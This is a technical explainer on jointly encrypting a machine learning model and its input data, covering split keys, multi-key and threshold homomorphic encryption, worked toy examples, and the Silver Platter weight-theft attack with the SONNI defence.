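# Encrypting an AI model together with its data so that neither can be read alone: methods and limits

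## What is encrypted, against whom, and who holds the keys

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of learned numbers, called weights. Running the trained model on a new input to get an answer is called inference. The weights and the input often belong to different owners. A company that has spent heavily on a model for spotting skin cancer does not want to share the weights, and the law may forbid a hospital to share its photographs. OpenMined's *Encrypted Deep Learning Classification with PyTorch & PySyft* notes that the hospital must ordinarily either upload its data or download the model, so one of the two owners has to reveal what it wanted to keep private. Certain kinds of cryptography let a computer run the model on the data while both stay encrypted, and some versions release the answer only if both owners help to decrypt it.

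Gentry, in *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data*, traces the idea of computing on encrypted data to a 1978 suggestion by Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos, who could not find a secure way to do it. Gentry published the first plausible construction in 2009. Xie, Bilenko and colleagues (2014), in *Crypto-Nets*, showed that a neural network could in principle run on encrypted inputs. By mid-2026, Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, had counted 20 systems that run language models of up to 8 billion weights on encrypted prompts, at roughly a ten-thousandth of normal speed. Much of this work protects only the data, and it is harder to determine whether the weights can be protected in the same way and still be useful.

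### Who wants what hidden from whom

Xie and colleagues split machine learning as a service into a data owner, a model owner and a compute provider. Often the model owner is also the compute provider and can leave the weights unencrypted on the server, because it controls the machine. *SONNI* (Sperling and Kulkarni, 2025) covers the case where the model owner rents computing power from an outsider. The data owner has a private input x, the model owner has a private function f (the architecture with its weights), and the server, which has no secrets of its own, computes f(x). Sperling and Kulkarni require that the server learn neither x, nor the weights, nor f(x); that the data owner learn f(x) but not the weights; and that the model owner learn neither x nor f(x). The output is hidden from the model owner because a diagnosis, for example, is as private as the photograph it is based on, and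 because in some applications one can rebuild the input from the output.

Ordinary encryption protects a file on a disk (at rest) or crossing a network (in transit), but a conventional machine must decrypt the file to compute with it. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), identifies this period of use as the remaining gap in cloud computing. While the model runs, anyone with enough control over the machine can read the weights and the input from memory. The NIST draft addresses this with sealed hardware, a part of the chip meant to keep out even the machine's operator. The purely cryptographic alternative is to compute on the server without decrypting there.

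The strength of this protection depends on how the parties may behave. Cryptographers call a party semi-honest, or honest but curious, if it follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from everything it has seen. A malicious party may deviate from the protocol in any way. Aloufi, Hu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Computing Blindfolded on Data Homomorphically Encrypted under Multiple Keys* that semi-honest snooping leaves no trace. A protocol therefore has to prevent it and cannot rely on detecting it. Guarding against malicious parties takes more computation, and many designs assume that no party is malicious. Protection also depends on whether two parties may collude, for instance the server and the data owner against the model owner.

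The published threat models give the weights limited protection. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (2026), which describes a system for running the language model Llama 3 8B on encrypted prompts, only the client holds the secret key, but the server keeps the weights in plaintext, and they are public under the threat model. *FHEON* (2025) also leaves the weights in plaintext, describes this as typical of models offered as a service, and mentions encrypted weights as a possible extension. *HeLayers* (2020) lets the model owner upload encrypted weights, in which case the server should learn only the model's structure, but it assumes that the server follows its instructions faithfully.

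When the weights are encrypted as well as the data, who can read either depends on who holds the secret key. Public-key encryption uses a pair of keys, one public and one secret. Gentry compares the public key to an open padlock: anyone can lock a box with it, but only its owner has the secret key that opens it. If the model owner and the data owner encrypt with the same public key, whoever holds the secret key can decrypt both the weights and the data if they obtain the encrypted copies. *Efficient Pruning for Machine Learning Under Homomorphic Encryption* (2022) describes some of the options. If the users and the model owner belong to one organisation, they can share the secret key. If only the model owner holds it, the model owner decrypts the answers and passes them on, and the users have to trust that the server will not collude with the model owner. If the data owner holds it, the model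 owner is at risk instead, because the data owner can decrypt the weights if the server leaks them.

### Three readings of "the model must take part in decryption"

The natural fix is to give the model owner some control over decryption. People describe this with phrases like "the data can be decrypted only together with the model", which could mean any of at least three constructions with very different properties.

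The simplest is a **split-key bundle**. Put the weights and the data into one archive and encrypt it under an ordinary key k. Then draw a random string k1 as long as k, and compute k2 = k XOR k1, where XOR compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. The model owner keeps k1, the data owner keeps k2, and the machine that made k erases it. To open the archive, the two owners compute k = k1 XOR k2. With 8-bit strings (real keys have 128 bits or more):

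| | |
|---|---|
| k1, held by the model owner | 10110010 |
| k2, held by the data owner | 01101100 |
| k = k1 XOR k2 | 11011110 |

A data owner who has only 01101100 knows nothing about k, since each of the 256 possible keys matches exactly one possible k1. NIST calls this *split knowledge*, which means splitting a key into shares so that each share alone reveals nothing about the key. Under NIST's definition, the holders can either put the key back together or each apply their own share to the protected data without reassembling the key.

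The XOR bundle protects the model and data only until the key k is rebuilt. The model cannot run inside the closed archive, so some machine has to rebuild k, unpack both files and compute on the unencrypted files. Whoever controls that machine can copy the weights, the data and k, and destroying k1 afterwards does not affect copies that already exist. The machine that made the archive is a similar weak point, because it also had to hold k and both files. The bundle is therefore a sound way to store or ship two files that should open only with both owners' consent, but it does not protect a model in use.

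One can also split the files themselves. OpenMined's tutorial divides both the weights and the images into random shares held by two workers, who compute on their shares by exchanging messages. A small network classified handwritten digits this way in about 33 milliseconds per image, with all the workers on a single laptop. The method is guaranteed to protect against honest-but-curious workers, but the two workers could reconstruct both the weights and the images if they pooled their shares.

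With **joint decryption**, the model owner and the data owner never share their secret keys. Each encrypts their input under their own public key, and the server computes on both sets of ciphertexts to produce an answer encrypted under both keys. Each owner then partially decrypts the answer with their secret key. Combining the two partial decryptions gives the plaintext, but neither reveals anything alone. The model can run without anyone decrypting the weights, and the model owner can block any answer by withholding their partial decryption.

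**Functional encryption** uses restricted secret keys that let the holder learn a specific function of the encrypted data and nothing else about it (Boneh, Sahai and Waters, *Functional Encryption*). If that function is a particular model, decrypting the data means running the model on it, and the key holder learns only the output. This guarantee covers the data, and hiding the model from the key holder is a separate requirement.

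### Computing on ciphertexts

Joint decryption assumes that a server can compute on data it cannot read. Gentry compares this to a jeweller who locks gold and diamonds in a glovebox and hands it to a worker. The worker assembles a ring through the gloves but cannot take anything out, then returns the box for the jeweller to unlock. The analogy is imperfect because the worker, unlike the server, can see the materials.

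Gentry illustrates the mathematics with a scheme by van Dijk, Gentry, Halevi and Vaikuntanathan that needs only whole numbers. The secret key is an odd number p. To encrypt a bit m, pick a small random number m′ that is odd if m is 1 and even if m is 0, pick a large random number q, and output

c = m′ + pq.

To decrypt, find how far c lies from the nearest multiple of p and check whether that distance is odd or even. The small number m′ is the noise. Take p = 101, far too small to be secure. Encrypt a 1 as 3 + 101 × 7 = 710, a 0 as 4 + 101 × 12 = 1216, and another 1 as 5 + 101 × 9 = 914. The server, which does not know p, can now do arithmetic on the three ciphertexts:

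| Server computes | Result | Distance from nearest multiple of 101 | Decrypts to | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 710 + 1216 | 1,926 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 710 × 1216 | 863,360 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 710 × 1216 × 914 | 789,111,040 | −41 | 1 | 0 |

The sum and the first product decrypt correctly. In the last row, the noise has grown to 3 × 4 × 5 = 60, which is more than half of 101, so the nearest multiple is the wrong one and the decrypted bit is wrong too. Additions add the noise together, but multiplications multiply it, so designers try to avoid long chains of multiplications. Addition and multiplication on single bits are enough to build any logic circuit, so a scheme that could do both without limit could compute anything.

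The scheme's security depends on how hard it is to find p from many numbers that are only near its multiples. For a security level λ, Gentry's sample parameters use λ bits for the noise, λ² bits for p and λ⁵ bits for q. At λ = 128, a single encrypted bit would fill about four gigabytes, so the scheme is useful for explaining the principle but far too inefficient for a neural network.

A larger p postpones the failure in the last row but does not remove it. Gentry's solution was bootstrapping. Decryption removes noise, but the server lacks the key to decrypt. If the key's owner supplies the secret key in encrypted form, the server can run the decryption procedure as a computation on ciphertexts. This produces a new ciphertext of the same message without revealing the message. In the jeweller's shop, the gloves stiffen after a minute, so the worker puts the box inside a second box that already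 contains the first box's key, opens the first box in there, and continues with fresh gloves. Bootstrapping adds noise of its own, so it helps only if the scheme can run its own decryption procedure with room left for at least one more addition or multiplication. The integer scheme narrowly fails this condition, so Gentry first had to simplify its decryption step. It is convenient to encrypt the secret key under its own matching public key, but security then depends on an additional assumption, called circular security, that is typically difficult to prove.

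Most work on encrypted neural networks uses CKKS, a scheme named after Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song. It handles whole vectors of numbers at once and treats noise much like rounding error. Decrypting the product of an encrypted m₁ and an encrypted m₂ gives m₁ · m₂ + ε, with ε small (Avitan, Baruch and colleagues, 2025, *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data*). One of the two factors may also be plaintext. A neural network layer mostly multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the results, so the server can do this arithmetic whether or not the model owner encrypts the weights.

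Other parts of a network suit CKKS less well. CKKS has no direct way to compare two numbers, so even picking the most likely next word requires a polynomial that approximates the comparison. Depth makes this worse because the degrees of the layers multiply. Xie and colleagues note that if each layer becomes a polynomial of degree d, a network of l layers becomes one of degree d to the power l, so ten layers of degree 2 give a polynomial of degree 1,024. A designer can choose parameters large enough for a fixed number of multiplications, which slows every operation, or spend extra computing time on bootstrapping along the way.

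### Hiding weights, controlling use, preventing copies

People who want to "protect a model" may have any of three goals. The first is to hide the weights, so that only their owner can read them. The second is to control use, so that the owner decides who gets answers from the model and can stop supplying them. The third is to prevent a working copy, so that nobody else has a model that does the same job, however they obtained it.

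Controlling who can use a model, hiding its weights, preventing others from copying its behavior, and proving that its results are correct are separate goals. A developer might publish weights that perform badly without a password, which is an attempt to control use but does not hide the weights. A company that keeps its weights on a server and sells answers hides the weights, but a customer can train a new model on those answers. *Cerium* (2025), a framework for encrypted inference on several graphics processors, excludes model stealing from its threat model because the client receives the outputs. It also excludes servers that return wrong results, since homomorphic encryption keeps data confidential but does not by itself prove that the computation was correct.

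Some protocols reveal far more than outputs. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) describes a protocol that shows the data owner the full intermediate values at every nonlinear step, and does not claim to keep the model confidential. If a layer only multiplies n input values by weights, n linearly independent input vectors and their outputs are enough to find the weights by solving linear equations. Xie and colleagues had already objected to a 2007 design by Orlandi and others, in which the data owner computes each nonlinear step, partly because it leaks information about the model.

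Joint decryption does better on the first two goals. If it works as intended, it hides the weights from both the server and the data owner, and it gives the model owner control because no answer can be decrypted without the model owner's participation. A thief who copied the encrypted weights off the server could compute with them but could not read the results. Joint decryption does not rule out a working copy of the model, however, because every answer the data owner reads reveals something about it.

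### What different kinds of evidence can show

A theorem about a construction covers every attack within a stated class, including attacks nobody has thought of yet, provided that some mathematical problem is hard and the parties stay within the threat model. It may have no bearing on whether the construction is fast enough to use. Judging speed requires timed implementations, each of which shows how long a particular model takes on particular hardware. A timing taken with plaintext weights can make the two-owner case look faster than it is, so it helps to check whether the weights were encrypted in the timed run.

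One successful attack is enough to disprove a claimed protection, but a failed attack shows only that one method did not work with the resources used. Deployed products show which compromises vendors and customers will accept and which flaws turn up in practice, though the vendor is often the one describing the product. Arguments for containing an AI system by encrypting it can establish what the cryptography would have to do and whether containment would follow if it did. Theorems and measured running times are needed to judge whether any existing scheme can do it.

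## How joint decryption works

Joint decryption requires a ciphertext that no single key can decrypt. Gentry's integer scheme doesn't provide this, because one secret number decrypts every ciphertext. CKKS and its close relatives hide a message by adding the product of a secret key and a public number to it, so a second owner can add another product made with their own key.

### A ciphertext under two keys

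Let A be the data owner, with secret key sA, and B the model owner, with secret key sB. A ciphertext under both keys has three parts, (c0, cA, cB), and the two secrets together open it:

c0 + cA·sA + cB·sB = Δ·m + e (mod q).

Here "mod q" means the remainder after division by q, m is the message, and e is the noise. The scaling factor Δ makes the message large relative to the noise, so dividing the result by Δ and rounding gives m.

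Take q = 97 and Δ = 24, which leaves room for the messages 0 to 3. This toy case is completely insecure, because anyone could try all 97 values of each secret. A real scheme uses polynomials with thousands of coefficients in place of the single numbers. Let sA = 5 and sB = 11, and let the ciphertext be (66, 20, 7). Then

66 + 20·5 + 7·11 = 243, which leaves 49 (mod 97),

and 49/24 is about 2.04, which rounds to m = 2. With only sA, the data owner gets as far as 66 + 100 = 166, which leaves 69. The missing term 7·sB could be any remainder from 0 to 96, depending on sB, so all four messages are still possible and the 69 tells A nothing.

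*Efficient Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption with Packed Ciphertexts* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2019) builds such ciphertexts out of ordinary ones. For example, A encrypts a 1 under its own key as (23, 20), because 23 + 20·5 leaves 26, which is 24 plus a noise of 2. B encrypts another 1 under its own key as (43, 7), because 43 + 7·11 leaves 23, which is 24 plus a noise of −1. Neither owner needs the other's key. The server puts a zero in the position for the other owner's key, giving (23, 20, 0) and (43, 0, 7), and adds the two position by position. The sum is (66, 20, 7), the encryption of 2 from above.

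### Partial decryption and smudging noise

To open the ciphertext without bringing the secrets together, each owner computes its own product and sends only that. A's product is 20·5 = 100, which leaves 3, and B's is 7·11 = 77. Sending these numbers as they are would give the keys away. Everyone can see that cA is 20, and dividing 3 by 20 modulo 97 gives sA = 5. Each owner therefore adds a random number, called smudging noise, before sending the result as its partial decryption:

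| | Own product (mod 97) | Smudging noise | Partial decryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the data owner | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| B, the model owner | 77 | 3 | 80 |

Whoever combines the two values adds them to c0, which gives 66 + 7 + 80 = 153, or 56 modulo 97. Since 56/24 is about 2.33, the result still rounds to 2. The total noise is now 8, the sum of the original 1 and the added 4 and 3, and rounding works as long as the total stays below 12, half of Δ. *Arbitrary-Threshold Fully Homomorphic Encryption with Lower Complexity* (2025) gives a similar general rule, in which the smudging noise and the ciphertext's noise must together stay under a fixed bound. When all N key holders take part, each may add up to one Nth of the total smudging noise allowed.

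Dividing A's noisy number by 20 now gives 44 instead of 5. In this small example, an attacker could still recover the 5 by trying a few noise values. With large polynomials, finding s from c and a noisy copy of c·s is the ring learning with errors problem, which cryptographers believe is hard. The scheme's security depends on that hardness.

Smudging noise must also hide the ciphertext's own noise e. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (Morona-Mínguez, Pérez-González and Pedrouzo-Ulloa, 2026) explains that an attacker who can isolate e can recover the secret key with linear algebra. CKKS makes e easy to isolate because it leaves the noise in the decrypted answer, so anyone who knows the exact answer can subtract it to find the noise. A client who holds the only key can avoid this problem by never showing the server a decrypted result,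 as in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026). Joint decryption does not allow this, because at least one owner must receive the other's partial decryption.

The noise needed for this is very large. Chen and colleagues require only that its variance be larger than that of the encryption noise, but the practical guideline that Morona-Mínguez and colleagues follow sets its variance at 2^λ times that of the ciphertext noise, where λ is the security level. At λ = 128, the smudging noise is typically 2⁶⁴ times as large as the noise it hides. This requires larger parameters, which can easily double the data that the parties send. The noise values also no longer fit in a normal machine word. *A Critical Look into Threshold Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) adds that noise of this size is likely to make CKKS much less precise.

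Two designs from 2026 need less smudging noise. In the protocol of Morona-Mínguez and colleagues, each party stores the noise it used when encrypting and cancels it during decryption, so the smudging noise no longer has to grow with λ. This works for averaging, where the parties can easily track the noise, but the protocol does not extend to a neural network. *Tulva* (2026) adds only a moderate amount of noise to each partial decryption, but its proof requires the underlying homomorphic scheme to stay secure when some information leaks, which is a stronger requirement than the usual definition of security.

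### Multiplying across keys

To run the network, the server has to multiply inputs under A's key by weights under B's. Write A's encrypted input as (x0, xA) and B's encrypted weight as (w0, wB). Multiplying the two decryption formulas gives

(x0 + xA·sA)(w0 + wB·sB) = x0·w0 + xA·w0·sA + x0·wB·sB + xA·wB·sA·sB.

The first three terms fit the three-part format. The last contains sA·sB, a product that neither owner can compute without learning the other's secret. The server could keep this term as a fourth part, but ciphertexts would then grow with every multiplication. Relinearization replaces the product with an expression that uses sA and sB only separately.

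The server does this with material that the owners publish in advance. All parties share a public random value a. B's public key is b ≈ −a·sB. A chooses a small random r and publishes an evaluation key with three parts. The first two, d0 and d1, encrypt r under A's own key, so that d0 + d1·sA ≈ r. The third, d2 ≈ r·a + sA, is A's secret with r·a as a mask. Multiplying d2 by sB gives

d2·sB ≈ r·a·sB + sA·sB ≈ −r·b + sA·sB.

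Adding r·b to both sides and replacing r with its encryption leads to

sA·sB ≈ b·d0 + (b·d1)·sA + d2·sB.

The server can compute all three coefficients, b·d0, b·d1 and d2, from published values. It multiplies each by xA·wB and adds the results to the other three parts of the ciphertext, which eliminates the fourth part.

The toy numbers confirm this, though they omit the noise that protects a real key. All arithmetic is modulo 97. Let a = 30, so b = −30·11 ≡ 58. Let A choose r = 2 and d1 = 40. Then d0 = 2 − 40·5 ≡ 93 and d2 = 2·30 + 5 = 65. The server computes 58·93 ≡ 59 and 58·40 ≡ 89. The formula gives 59 + 89·5 + 65·11 = 1,219 ≡ 55, which equals 5·11.

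Multiplying d0 by b also multiplies the noise in d0, and b can be almost as large as q. In a real scheme, the server therefore cuts b into small digits, and A publishes a separate copy of the evaluation key for each digit position, so that the server only multiplies noise by small numbers. Since A's evaluation key is in effect an encryption of sA under sA itself, the scheme also needs the circular security assumption. Chen and colleagues note that ordinary homomorphic schemes already rely on an assumption at least as strong.

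The method requires a small amount of common setup, because it fails unless the owners all use the same value a. *Multi-key Fully Homomorphic Encryption with Non-Interactive Setup in the Plain Model* (Min, Park and Song, 2026) presents the first scheme based on ring learning with errors that needs no trusted or interactive setup, and shows how to convert CKKS to it.

### From upload to result

Chen and colleagues tested their scheme with a model owner, a data owner and a cloud server. The model was a small network for recognizing handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images. It had a convolutional layer with 845 outputs, a layer with 64 outputs and a final layer with 10, one for each digit. Between layers it squared every value, since squaring takes only one multiplication. The network had about 54,800 weights, not counting the constants that each layer adds.

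The protocol runs as follows:

1. Each owner generates a secret key, a public key and an evaluation key, and publishes the last two. At the parameters used, these were 7 MB and 21 MB.
2. The model owner encrypts the trained weights once and uploads them. This took 236 milliseconds and produced 18.5 MB.
3. The data owner encrypts an image as a single ciphertext of 1.75 MB, which took 31 milliseconds, and uploads it.
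4. The server runs the network on the two sets of ciphertexts. Neither owner needs to be online.
5. The server returns one ciphertext under both keys. The owners partially decrypt it, and merging the two parts gives ten scores, the highest of which marks the predicted digit.

Some positions in the server's encrypted vectors hold partial sums from inside the network. Decrypting these along with the answer would reveal something about the weights, so the server first multiplies the vector by a pattern of ones and zeros that sets those positions to zero.

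The server's work in step 4 took 1,797 milliseconds per image on one thread of a laptop, mostly for the convolutional layer and the layer after it. Accuracy was about 98.4%, the same as without encryption. One CKKS multiplication with relinearization took 59 milliseconds with one key, 165 with two, 521 with four and 1,845 with eight, though the one-key figure is meant only as a rough reference point.

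The 1.8-second figure from 2019 is now out of date. *NPUFHE* (2026), a CKKS system for a specialised AI chip, classifies an MNIST image in 0.02 seconds. It also runs ResNet-20, a much deeper network for small colour photographs, in 9.87 seconds, but with the weights in plaintext. The 2019 figure may also be too low by current security standards. Chen and colleagues' parameters kept the encrypted result within 2⁻³² of the unencrypted one, which they considered enough room for smudging noise. Noise 2⁶⁴ times as large as that bound would be around four billion and would make the scores unreadable. Unless the true error was far below the bound, following the later guideline would require larger parameters. In the same tests, the next larger set made a two-key multiplication about eight times slower.

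In Chen and colleagues' comparison with other protocols of the time, Gazelle took only 0.03 seconds per image, but both parties had to stay online and exchange messages at every layer. E2DM, which encrypted the model and the data under the same key, took 28.59 seconds for a single image and relied on a third party to hold the secret key. Joint decryption removes the need for that third party.

### Separate keys or one shared key

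The scheme described so far is multi-key encryption, in which each owner makes its own key pair and the keys are combined only in the ciphertexts. In threshold encryption, the owners instead create one joint public key at the start, and each keeps a share of the matching secret key. A picks sA and publishes −a·sA plus noise, and B does the same with sB. The sum of the two published values is a public key for the secret S = sA + sB, which no one ever computes.

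A ciphertext under the joint key has only two parts. With the toy secrets, S is 16, and (34, 7) is an encryption of 2, because 34 + 7·16 = 146, which leaves 49 as before. A's partial decryption is 7·5 = 35 plus noise, and B's is 7·11 = 77 plus noise. Without the noise, 34 + 35 + 77 is again 146. The server handles the ciphertext like any other and computes with it at close to ordinary speed. However, the owners must first cooperate in a setup phase, in particular to make an evaluation key for S², a value neither of them knows.

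According to Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption with Application to Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, the main weakness of threshold encryption is that all participants must be known at setup. A model owner with a thousand customers would need a separate joint key for each one and would have to encrypt and upload the weights a thousand times. With multi-key encryption, one encrypted copy serves every customer and new customers can join at any time, but ciphertexts grow with the number of keys and multiplication slows down.

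Multi-key and threshold encryption also differ in who can decrypt the uploads. Under multi-key encryption, each upload is encrypted under its owner's key until the server combines them, so the data owner can still decrypt its own image alone, and the model owner its own weights. Under threshold encryption, decrypting either upload requires both owners from the start. Only threshold encryption therefore meets the literal requirement that the data can be decrypted only with the model owner's participation. The data owner then has to keep an unencrypted copy of its data or ask the model owner for help.

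Threshold schemes can also let a smaller group decrypt. In *HE-OFT* (2026), only a group of at least t of the N key holders can decrypt a ciphertext, and any such group can, although the implementation sets t equal to N. Lowering t is useful if a key holder may drop out, but it can let the others decrypt a party's model or data without that party's participation. If a model owner and three hospitals agreed that any three of the four could decrypt, the hospitals could decrypt the model's weights without the owner.

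Papers do not use the terms "multi-key" and "threshold" consistently. *PRoVeFL* (2026) calls its scheme multi-key, but it is threshold encryption as defined here, because the parties combine their key shares into a group public key and must all cooperate to decrypt. The most reliable way to tell the two apart is to check whether the parties had to build a joint key before anyone could encrypt.

### Several model owners

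Sometimes a client wants an answer that draws on several companies' models. *Collaborative Homomorphic Computation on Data Encrypted under Multiple Keys* (Aloufi and Hu, 2019) gives the example of credit agencies that could assess a customer jointly but will not hand over their models. Its scheme uses both kinds of encryption. The model owners seldom change, so they set up one threshold key among themselves and encrypt their models under it. Clients change often, so each makes its own key, and the server joins the two keys when a request arrives.

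In their worked example, each model owner contributes a decision tree, a model that sorts a case by a series of yes-or-no comparisons. The server compares the client's encrypted values with the encrypted cut-off points, follows each tree to a class label and counts the labels like votes, all without decrypting anything. For three model owners and 1,000 clients, Aloufi and Hu's formulas give these figures:

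| | Encrypted copies of each model | Polynomials per combined ciphertext |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold only | 1,000 | 2 |
| Multi-key only | 1 | 8 |
| Both combined | 1 | 4 |

The multi-key row is for the older scheme that Aloufi and Hu built on, which uses two polynomials for every key. The scheme of Chen and colleagues adds only one polynomial per key and would need five. The combined scheme needs four regardless of the number of model owners. Decryption still requires the client and every model owner, so any company can block an answer by refusing to take part, and no answers can be decrypted while even one company is offline.

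### Joint keys and larger models

Encrypted inference on large language models still mostly uses plaintext weights, as in *Cerium* and *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*. Avitan and colleagues describe encrypted weights as one of the two common settings for language models and say that their method works in both, differing only in speed. Encrypted weights take up a lot of space. In the 2019 test, each encrypted weight took up about 340 bytes. At that rate, a model with 8 billion weights would take up about 2.7 terabytes.

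*PrivDNN* (2026) reduces computation by encrypting only part of a network. Most neurons stay in plaintext and run at normal speed, which makes larger networks practical but lets whoever runs the network read those neurons' weights. Whether encrypting the rest is enough to protect the model has to be tested empirically, because it cannot be proved from the hardness of a mathematical problem.

Researchers have used joint keys more in training than in inference. In federated learning, several parties train a common model by each computing an update on its own data and sending only the update. The server only has to average the updates, which takes additions but no long chains of multiplications. HE-OFT goes further and applies threshold CKKS to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Two of its operations would also suit a model owner and a data owner. A key switch converts a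 result under the joint key into one that only a chosen party can decrypt, so the data owner could receive an answer that the model owner never sees. A collective refresh restores a ciphertext's capacity for multiplication, as bootstrapping does, but every key holder must contribute to it. For a deep network, the model owner would have to take part repeatedly during the computation.

### What a semi-honest party learns

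Cryptographers express "learns nothing more" with a thought experiment called simulation. If a party could have produced everything it saw using only its own input and its intended answer, then it learned nothing else from the protocol. Wu and colleagues define the security of multi-key encryption this way, requiring that no efficient test can distinguish the real messages from simulated ones.

The toy case shows how this applies to the data owner, A, which knows its own secret, 5, and the answer, 2. Without any message from B, A can calculate what B's product should have been: 2·24 − 66 − 20·5 = −118, which leaves 76. B's real product was 77. The difference of 1 is the ciphertext's noise e, the only thing in B's message that A could not have worked out alone. If B adds smudging noise vastly larger than e, A cannot tell a message based on 77 from one based on 76, which is the reason for the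 factor of 2⁶⁴.

If the server receives no partial decryptions, it sees only ciphertexts and public keys. It learns the shape of the network and the size of the inputs but nothing about the weights, the image or the answer. The data owner learns the answer and whatever can be inferred from it. The model owner learns nothing about the image or the answer if it sends its partial decryption to the data owner and gets none back. If the owners exchange partial decryptions, both can read the answer. The limits on what the server and the model owner can learn depend on the ring learning with errors and circular security assumptions. The limit on what the data owner can learn also requires enough smudging noise.

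Chen and colleagues state that the server can collude with one owner without learning the other's input, citing the security of the encryption. That argument covers the ciphertexts but not the partial decryptions, and Wu and colleagues found that these leak inputs when the server only adds ciphertexts, as in federated learning. In the toy sum (66, 20, 7), the second part is still the 20 from A's original ciphertext (23, 20). A server that collects the partial decryptions to merge them should learn only that the sum is 2. But it can add A's partial decryption, 7, to the 23 from A's upload. The result is 30, and 30/24 rounds to 1, which is A's private input. Smudging noise doesn't prevent this, because the owners choose it small enough to round away.

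Wu and colleagues repair the scheme by having each party add an encryption of a random value, which hides its input and cancels out only when everyone's partial decryptions are combined. In their federated learning tests, this less than doubled the running time and traffic. The leak does not carry over directly to the digit classifier, because multiplication and relinearization mix the parts of the ciphertexts and the result no longer contains a part of anyone's original upload. The simulation argument is still stronger than this one, since it covers every way of analysing the messages. Afshar and Goyal (2026) make simulatable decryption an explicit goal of their construction in *Fully-Succinct Multi-Key FHE & Rate-1 Simulatable Threshold Decryption from LWE*.

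All these guarantees assume that the ciphertext the owners partially decrypt is the output of the agreed network. The model owner cannot check this by looking at the ciphertext, and Sperling and Kulkarni point out that a cheating server could send the data owner the encrypted weights instead of the answer.

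## Where the joint decryption guarantee stops: cheating parties and hardness assumptions

A cheating server can exploit the fact that the model owner cannot read the ciphertext it helps to decrypt.

### The Silver Platter attack

Sperling and Kulkarni describe a "Silver Platter" attack on the protocol of Chen and colleagues, in which the server colludes with the data owner. The server already holds the weights, encrypted under the model owner's key. It converts them into a ciphertext under both keys and returns this in place of the answer. The model owner partially decrypts it as usual, and the data owner finishes the decryption and obtains the exact weights.

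The toy numbers from the two-key example (modulus 97, scaling factor 24, secrets 5 and 11) show why the model owner notices nothing. It had uploaded (43, 7), an encryption of a weight of 1. The server adds an encryption of zero under each owner's public key, which changes the numbers but not the encrypted weight, and gets (38, 31, 20). To the model owner, the 20 looks as random as the 7 in the honest answer, so it computes 20·11, which is 26 modulo 97, adds smudging noise of 3 and sends 29. The data owner computes 38 + 31·5 + 29 = 222, which is 28 modulo 97. Since 28/24 is about 1.17, which rounds to 1, the data owner learns that the weight is 1.

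A few false answers can reveal a whole small model. The encrypted weights of Chen and colleagues' digit classifier took up 18.5 MB, and an encrypted image took up 1.75 MB. If each weight ciphertext were the same size as the encrypted image, about eleven false answers would reveal the entire network.

Chen and colleagues claim security only against parties who follow the protocol, so the attack does not contradict their claim. The server doesn't need an outside accomplice if its operator can sign up as a customer. The model owner could stop the theft by reading each result before releasing it, but would then see the patient's diagnosis. A server colluding with the model owner could even send the owner the patient's photograph in the same way.

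### Hidden test values

Sperling and Kulkarni propose a defence called SONNI, which lets the model owner check the server's work without reading the answer. A CKKS ciphertext holds many numbers, each in its own slot. The data owner leaves some slots empty, and the model owner fills them with secret test inputs y. The model owner then shuffles the slots and arranges the encrypted weights to match, so that the server computes the model f on the data x and a random function g of the same form on y. The server cannot tell which slots hold f(x) and which hold g(y), but the model owner knows g and y and can calculate g(y) to check the server's work.

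When the result comes back, the model owner multiplies every slot by a secret random number and sends the data owner a partial decryption of this masked result. Here is an invented example with four slots:

| Slot | Server's result | Secret multiplier | Data owner sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, answer | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.28 |
| 2, answer | 0.1 | −0.8 | −0.08 |
| 3, test | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| 4, answer | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |

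The model owner now reveals which slot is the test. The data owner rounds the value in that slot to remove the CKKS noise and returns its hash, a short digest that is hard to reverse. The model owner expects the hash of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. If the hashes match, the model owner releases the multipliers and the data owner divides them out. If the server had put a stolen weight of 0.9 in slot 3, the data owner would see 0.54 and could not produce the right hash, so the model owner would keep the multipliers secret.

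A theft goes unnoticed only if every stolen weight lands in an answer slot. With d answer slots and m test slots, the chance of stealing k weights is at most

(d / (d + m))^k,

plus the negligible chances of breaking the encryption or the hash. For a model with 32,768 weights and 2 test slots out of 1,024, this gives (1022/1024)^32768, or about 1.51 × 10⁻²⁸. The two test slots reduce the room for useful data by 0.2%. Both figures come from the formula, not from attacks on a running system.

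The tiny probability applies to stealing the whole model. A server that steals one weight per query has a 99.8% chance of escaping notice each time, so it would collect about 500 weights on average before the first alarm. By the same formula, it has about a 53% chance of taking 328 weights, or 1% of this model, unnoticed. Using more test slots makes theft easier to detect. Sperling and Kulkarni calculate that a server hiding ten weights in one ciphertext succeeds with probability 0.952 against 4 test slots, 0.720 against 32 and 0.0009 against 512, though 512 test slots use up half the ciphertext. They argue that losing a few weights does little harm and that a hosting company would not risk its contract over them. Their argument is reasonable for a commercial hosting company, but less so if the server's operator values the model above the contract.

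The proof also assumes that each slot carries only one stolen weight, but a server could pack two low-precision weights into a single number. The masking also has a small gap, because multiplying zero by anything gives zero. Even a failed theft therefore reveals which of the stolen weights are zero.

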